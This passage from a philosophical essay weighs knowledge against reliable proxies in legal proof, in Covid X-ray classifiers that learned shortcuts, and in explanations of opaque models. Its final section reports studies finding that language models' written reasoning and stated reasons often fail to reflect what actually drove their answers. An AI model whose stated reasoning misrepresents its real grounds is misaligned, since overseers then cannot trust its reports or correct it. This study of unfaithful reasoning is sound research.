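Ross seems right that a verdict of guilt is more than a prediction. But his argument supports acquitting the prisoner only if a reasonable person couldn't believe, given odds of 99 to 1, that he took part. Many people do hesitate to believe it outright, as they hesitate to believe that their lottery ticket has lost. Papineau would say that this hesitation is the habit he is criticising. Ross also notes that DNA evidence, which courts use routinely, seems to be purely statistical too, and that some people think it should be enough to convict by itself. If jurors can believe someone guilty because only one person in a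 billion would match the sample, it is hard to see why a high enough percentage couldn't justify the same belief about the prisoner.

Other philosophers of law accept that guilt is highly probable but still reject the conviction. Littlejohn, in *Truth, Knowledge, and the Standard of Proof in Criminal Law*, grants that expected value seems to favour convicting on statistics, but argues that doing so would still be wrong. Krauss (2022), in *Statistical Evidence*, doubts that appeals to knowledge or belief can show that statistics are insufficient. *Law, Philosophy and the Susceptible Skins of Living Beings* takes a middle position, on which knowledge may explain why courts treat the two kinds of evidence differently but can't justify the difference. It adds that no discovery in epistemology should change how a judge decides the blue bus case.

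Knowledge isn't always enough in court, either. *The Value of Knowledge and Other Epistemic Standings* describes a lawyer, Lawla, who finds conclusive evidence that her client is innocent of murder. She obtained it illegally, so the judge excludes it and the client goes to prison for life. Lawla knows that he is innocent, but he needed her to be able to prove it in court. In Craig's terms, she has the truth, but the court can't use her as an informant.

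### Would an inquirer notice the difference?

Papineau objects to caring about knowledge because it leads people to discard good evidence, while Mark Kaplan objects that part of the concept makes no difference to how they inquire. If the owner of the stopped clock wants to inquire responsibly, she can ask whether she has good grounds for thinking that it is three o'clock, and look for some if she doesn't. But once she has good grounds, she can check that she isn't in a Gettier case only by looking for more. Someone who aims at knowledge would therefore conduct the same inquiry as someone who aims only at justified belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Gettier cases are presumably rare. People who have good grounds and a true belief nearly always have knowledge too, so they may mistake the value of the grounds for the value of knowledge.

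Millar's account suggests a reply. Inquirers want to be able to tell that they have succeeded, and a justified belief isn't enough for that, since for all they know they are in a Gettier case. Someone who sees her keys on the table can tell that she has succeeded. But the clock's owner would say the same of herself, and nothing in her inquiry would have shown her that she was wrong. So Kaplan seems to be right about what she can do at the time.

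A woman who reads the time from a stopped clock may happen to be right. A neighbour who has noticed that the clock is stopped, but has no watch, shouldn't ask her the time, even if she would give him the right answer today. He can use the distinction between knowing and being right by luck, although she can't apply it to herself because she doesn't realise the clock is stopped. This fits Craig's view that people need the concept of knowledge mainly for judging others.

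### If everyone knew that the proxy never failed

In most of these arguments the proxy might be wrong, or people can't be sure that it is right. Suppose instead that muddy boots and malaria always go together in the doctor's district, and that everybody knows this. A doctor who sees the mud can then infer, and on most accounts know, that the patient has malaria. The comparison is now between knowing from the mud and knowing from the parasite, rather than between knowledge and something less.

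An inquirer in the district would have no reason to prefer the colleague with the microscope. Either doctor could settle the question, assure the patient, and prescribe the drug. Papineau would have no errors to object to, as long as nobody rejected the boots as evidence because they were indirect.

Courts seem different, because people change their behaviour in response to what courts do. Imagine a town where every thief has a birthmark on his left hand and nobody else does. If the judges start convicting people because of the birthmark, a man who has one will go to prison whether or not he steals, and everyone else can steal safely. The birthmark would probably soon stop being a good sign of theft. This is Enoch, Spectre and Fisher's argument again, and it shows that a sign's perfect record isn't enough if relying on the sign would make it inaccurate. But if the birthmark were certain to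 remain accurate whatever the judges did, their rule would cause no extra thefts, and the argument from incentives would no longer apply.

A thief convicted in that town could still complain that the court had looked at his hand rather than at anything he did. Avraham would probably sympathise, and so might many people who agree that the verdict was correct. If the complaint is a good one, it is about what courts owe the people they punish. A patient with malaria could hardly make the same complaint about a doctor who looked at his boots and gave him the right drug.

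## Machine-learning models that are right by way of a proxy

In 2020, several research groups built programs that worked much like the imaginary doctor who diagnoses malaria from muddy boots. They trained neural networks to detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays and reported that the networks performed very well. Training adjusts a network until its outputs match the labels on the examples, without specifying which parts of an image matter, so the network can use any feature that correlates with the labels.

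### The Covid X-rays

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a system to find out what it had learned. The images of Covid patients came from an online collection of 408 X-rays, mostly taken from journal figures and websites. The images of patients without Covid came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two collections, even in cropping or lettering, therefore perfectly predicted Covid in the training data.

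The networks did well on new images from the same two collections, but lost half their predictive performance on images from hospitals in and around Valencia, Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also lost performance when tested on the first two collections, even though the Spanish images all came from one region. Simpler networks didn't close the gap, and counting a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen evidence of Covid in it didn't help either.

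DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to the output, to see what the networks were using. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image and the markers that show which side of the body is which. These markers looked different in the two collections, so the researchers swapped them between an image of a patient with Covid and an image of a patient without it. The network's odds of Covid rose by a factor of about a million for the patient without Covid and fell by a factor of nearly 280 for the patient with it. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, only four raised the odds by more, and none lowered them by more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the Covid collection, multiplied the odds by about 700.

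The networks probably used some real signs of disease too, but DeGrave and colleagues concluded that these accounted for only a minority of their performance. Even some of the accuracy that remained on the Spanish images may have been spurious. Covid patients were positioned differently from the others in both sets of images, so a network could still use posture in Valencia without the test revealing it, just as the country doctor's method could still work in another district with a marsh and an unpaved road.

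The same problem arises outside Covid. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* describes a network trained on X-rays from two hospital systems. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The network scored 0.931 on the hospitals it was trained on and 0.815 at a third. But ranking patients only by how common pneumonia was at their hospital scored 0.861 on the first two.

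Better data can remove some of these shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in a public Covid dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Correcting for a shortcut after the fact is harder. Janizek told the Allen School (2021), his computer science department, that the usual techniques don't work when the disease and the source of the data are perfectly correlated.

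### Trusting what nobody can check

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, argue against requiring people to follow how a computer simulation works before they trust it, a demand similar to one that might be made of networks. A simulation can run through far more steps than anyone could check, so if people had to check every step, hardly anyone would be justified in believing the results of most simulations.

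Their alternative, computational reliabilism, is a version of Goldman's theory. It holds that a person is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable. *Beyond transparency* (2025) extends this view to algorithms in general and says the view doesn't depend on revealing their internal mechanisms.

A good record is only one of four sources of reliability that Durán and Formanek describe. Researchers can also test whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether the results match measurements. They can compare models built in different ways, such as two very different simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy, to see whether a result is an artefact of one of them. They can also ask experts, though Durán and Formanek think expert opinion is rather weak support by itself. Durán and Formanek are stricter than ordinary reliabilists, because they require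 researchers who rely on one of these checks to be able to give reasons for thinking it reliable.

A computational reliabilist can easily explain what was wrong with the Covid networks, because they did well on familiar images but much worse on others. The harder case is a network that relies on patients' posture but is nearly always right wherever anyone uses it, since nothing is wrong with its reliability.

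### Does a hospital need to know?

Vandenburgh thinks people still shouldn't trust a network like that. He defines trusting an algorithm as treating its output as sufficient for belief. He also holds that people should believe only what they know, so he concludes that an algorithm is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. The algorithm must therefore rely on the right features and stay correct when circumstances vary.

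Part of his case is that high accuracy can be easy to achieve. If 2 per cent of patients have a disease, a model that always predicts its absence is right 98 per cent of the time. This is a good objection to quoting a single figure for accuracy, but a reliabilist can meet it by measuring accuracy separately for patients with the disease and those without it.

Vandenburgh's examples of changing circumstances are more persuasive. Suppose a network distinguishes Covid patients from healthy people but mistakes SARS, a related disease, for Covid. It will do well where SARS is rare. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even its correct diagnoses are unsafe, because the patient could easily have been one with SARS, whom the network would have misdiagnosed. Vandenburgh compares this to the barn façades. He thinks the possibility of fooling a network matters only if someone is likely to try, since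 people can be fooled too.

One of Vandenburgh's examples suggests that his requirement about "the right features" is less demanding than it sounds. A tiny model classifies a number *x* as 0 or 1. It also receives an irrelevant number *y*, which is 0 or 1 as well. It calculates *x* + 0.3*xy* and outputs 1 if the result is more than 0.5. When *x* is 0 the result is 0, and when *x* is 1 the result is 1 or 1.3, so the output is right whatever *y* is. Vandenburgh accepts that the model's outputs are safe even though the model uses *y*. So he objects to proxies mostly because they could easily cause mistakes.

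The premise that people need knowledge before they act is doubtful for a hospital. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 arriving patients have Covid, and that a network flags 90 of them along with 45 of the other 900. Two thirds of the flagged patients are infected. Nobody knows that any particular flagged patient is infected, but the hospital can act on the probability, as the owner of a lottery ticket can. It should probably isolate all 135, because a few nights in a side room do less harm than an outbreak.

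The hospital still needs good grounds for the probability. If the network depends on lettering, and this hospital's markers look different, it might flag only 50 of the infected patients and 225 of the others. Then 18 per cent of the flagged patients would be infected, not 67 per cent. Knowledge of how well the network performs in this hospital seems to matter here, rather than knowledge of each diagnosis.

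Vandenburgh could reply that isolating someone on a two-thirds chance doesn't count as trusting the network in his sense. That's fair, but then a hospital can make good use of an algorithm it doesn't trust. His premise is more plausible for decisions that resemble a verdict, such as accusing someone of benefit fraud. He mentions that people can reasonably object when an algorithm makes decisions about them based on the wrong features, and that objection doesn't depend on the kind of calculation the hospital makes.

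### Right on every input

Some scientists train a network to make predictions, use a saliency map or a similar method to find out which features it relies on, and infer that those features are important in the world. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that this inference fails however good the model and the explanation are.

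A model is reliable if its predictions match what happens, and an explanation is faithful if it correctly describes the model. Neither involves comparing how the model works with how the phenomenon works, so Oh and Jin think that even together they can't justify a claim about the phenomenon's causes or mechanism. They support this with three cases, in each of which the model agrees with the world more widely than in the last, much like the grades of agreement between a sign and a fact.

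The saliency maps for the Covid networks were faithful, since swapping the markers changed the networks' output. But they highlighted markers and lungs in the same way, so the maps alone couldn't show which was a real sign of disease. To tell the two apart, the researchers had to know where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

Next they suppose that posture goes along with the disease in every population anyone can test. Imagine two models, one that uses signs of disease in the lungs and one that uses posture. Both give the same answers for every available patient, so no test of those answers can distinguish them. Adding another hospital doesn't help, because posture would go along with the disease there too. The problem showed up in Valencia because the two didn't go together there.

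A patient who had the disease but lay on the table as healthy patients do could show whether the model detects the disease or only the posture. Such a case will never turn up by itself, so someone has to create it. A researcher could edit an image to add signs of disease without changing the posture, or find a ward that positions every patient the same way. Either way, she must already have some idea of what the disease looks like or where posture no longer correlates with it. Oh and Jin argue that neither the model nor its explanation can supply this information.

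Finally, they suppose that the model is right on every possible input and uses no spurious features. It may still work differently from the phenomenon it predicts. Suppose a child builds a staircase of bricks, with one brick in the first column, two in the second, and so on. One program predicts the total by adding up the columns. Another multiplies the number of columns by one more than itself and halves the result. Both get 55 for ten columns, and they will always agree. But a faithful account of the second program includes multiplying and halving, which the child didn't do.

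A scientist who had the adding program and took its structure to be the child's method would be right, but only by luck, as in a Gettier case. According to Oh and Jin, she wouldn't know that this was the child's method, because she would have had exactly the same grounds if she had been given the other program, and then she would have been wrong.

Perfect prediction can still be evidence about structure, because it rules out rivals. Oh and Jin therefore go too far when they say that credentials which hold equally well when a belief is false can't be what justifies it when it is true. Suppose there are ten equally likely candidates for how the child works, only one of them correct, and eight make wrong predictions. Eliminating those eight raises the chance that a remaining candidate is correct from one in ten to one in two. Oh and Jin could answer that the list of candidates, and the assumption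 that they are equally likely, came from outside the model. That seems right, but most scientific evidence seems to work the same way.

Durán and Formanek are more optimistic about simulations. They think that if many different models share a core and all produce a result that also occurs in the world, the core very likely corresponds to the real cause. The staircase example suggests some caution, because a hundred programs that all multiply and halve would give the same total, and it would match the number of bricks. This would show that multiplying and halving is enough to get the total, but not that the child does it that way.

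A scientist could instead build the right structure into the model from the start. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation of the model might then describe the world correctly, but only because she put the structure there herself. She will usually have fixed only the main steps, so the model can still carry out each one in ways she didn't specify.

### An answer and an explanation

Oh and Jin don't think any of this makes predictions untrustworthy. They agree with reliabilists that someone can be justified in believing a model's prediction "with no further account of why". They object only to treating a successful model as a guide to how the world works. They also allow that such a model can suggest hypotheses, as long as independent theory or evidence supports them or they can be tested.

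This concession matters because people often confuse the two. Either program gives the number 55 to someone ordering bricks for the staircase, but someone who wants to understand what the child is doing needs more than the total. She might ask how many bricks the child will have laid after finishing the fourth of the ten columns. The adding program computes that answer, 10, on its way to 55, while the other program computes it only if someone thinks to run it for a staircase of four columns.

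Similarly, a hospital that wants to know which patients have Covid has good reason to worry about a network that fails in Valencia, and some reason to worry about one that relies on posture, because radiographers might change how they position patients. It has no reason to worry about a network that is right on every possible input, even if its workings don't resemble those of a lung disease. A researcher who wants to know what Covid does to the lungs has to worry about all three networks.

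### Whether stated reasons drive the answers

Unlike an X-ray classifier, a language model can give reasons for its answers in words. If those were reliably its actual reasons, people could discover a proxy just by asking. Two studies from 2026 suggest that they can't rely on asking.

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, tested twelve open models that write out their reasoning before they answer, using 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, law and computer code. For each problem, they planted a passage of plausible but flawed reasoning at the start of the model's own reasoning and let the model continue. To count as faithful on that problem, the model's reasoning and answer had to fit together, both with and without the planted passage, unless it openly explained a change of position. The passage also had to change the position the model reached. They left out problems where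 the passage supported what the model had concluded without it.

The models were unfaithful in 49.7 per cent of cases. They were faithful in 24 per cent of the coding problems and 28 per cent of the mathematical problems, compared with 70 per cent of the legal problems. Han and colleagues also compared differently trained versions of the same model. In two model families, adding a training stage that mainly rewards correct answers lowered the faithful share from 60 to 46 per cent in one and from 61 to 51 per cent in the other.

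The study found no reliable link between accuracy and faithfulness. After allowing for differences between models and tasks, the correlation was 0.09, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.31, which doesn't rule out a modest link.

An unfaithful model isn't necessarily worse for someone who only wants the answer. Suppose a model has correctly calculated a sum as 42, and the planted passage argues for 48. If the model accepts the passage in its reasoning but still answers 42 without mentioning the mistake, it counts as unfaithful even though its answer is right. It would count as faithful if it followed the passage to the wrong answer, 48. *RFEval* shows that a correct answer is weak evidence that the reasoning written above it produced it. The paper doesn't identify what did produce the answers, so it can't show that any of them came from a proxy.

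Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tried to find out what drives language models' choices. They asked models to choose between two options, such as two drugs, and to name the attribute that mattered most. Each option was low, medium or high on four attributes, and neither was better on all of them. They used 400 of these problems per theme to estimate how much weight a model gave to each attribute, then used the weights to predict its choices on 100 new problems.

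The attribute with the most weight doesn't always contribute the most to a choice. In an invented example, efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and safety a weight of 1. If one drug is one level better than another on efficacy and two levels better on safety, efficacy contributes 1.5 to the choice and safety contributes 2.

The weights predicted 80.4 per cent of the choices, so the models weren't choosing at random. But the attribute a model named was the main driver only 61.0 per cent of the time. Some of the mismatches occurred when two attributes contributed almost equally. The mismatch rate was 42 per cent in the closest cases and 11 per cent when the leading attribute was clearly ahead. The models also almost never named an absurd attribute, such as the thickness of the border on the label.

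The inferred driver is only an estimate, so Freedman and Toni checked it by removing information. In 314 cases where the inferred driver differed from the attribute the model had named, removing the inferred driver changed the model's choice 59 per cent of the time, and removing the named attribute changed it 36 per cent of the time. The named attributes therefore often mattered, but less than the inferred ones. The models were small, the choices were artificial, and the problems were deliberately open-ended, with no correct answer. The study therefore can't show that a model was right by way of a proxy, only that asking the model what drove its choice wouldn't have been a dependable way to find out.

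A correct explanation doesn't guarantee success either. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had language models tune compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, and adjust the settings for training other models. When the models could observe little of what affected the results, their rate of success was 31 percentage points higher than their rate of correct explanation. When they could observe a lot, it was 30 points lower. The explanations were equally coherent in both cases, so a reader couldn't have told the cases apart from the wording.

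Removing an attribute from a description, like swapping the markers on an X-ray, shows what a model's output depends on, so it is a better test than asking the model. It still doesn't show whether that attribute is a proxy. If the country doctor truthfully tells us that she based her diagnosis on the patient's muddy boots, we know how she reached it, but we have to know that mosquitoes spread the disease to see that the mud doesn't cause it.
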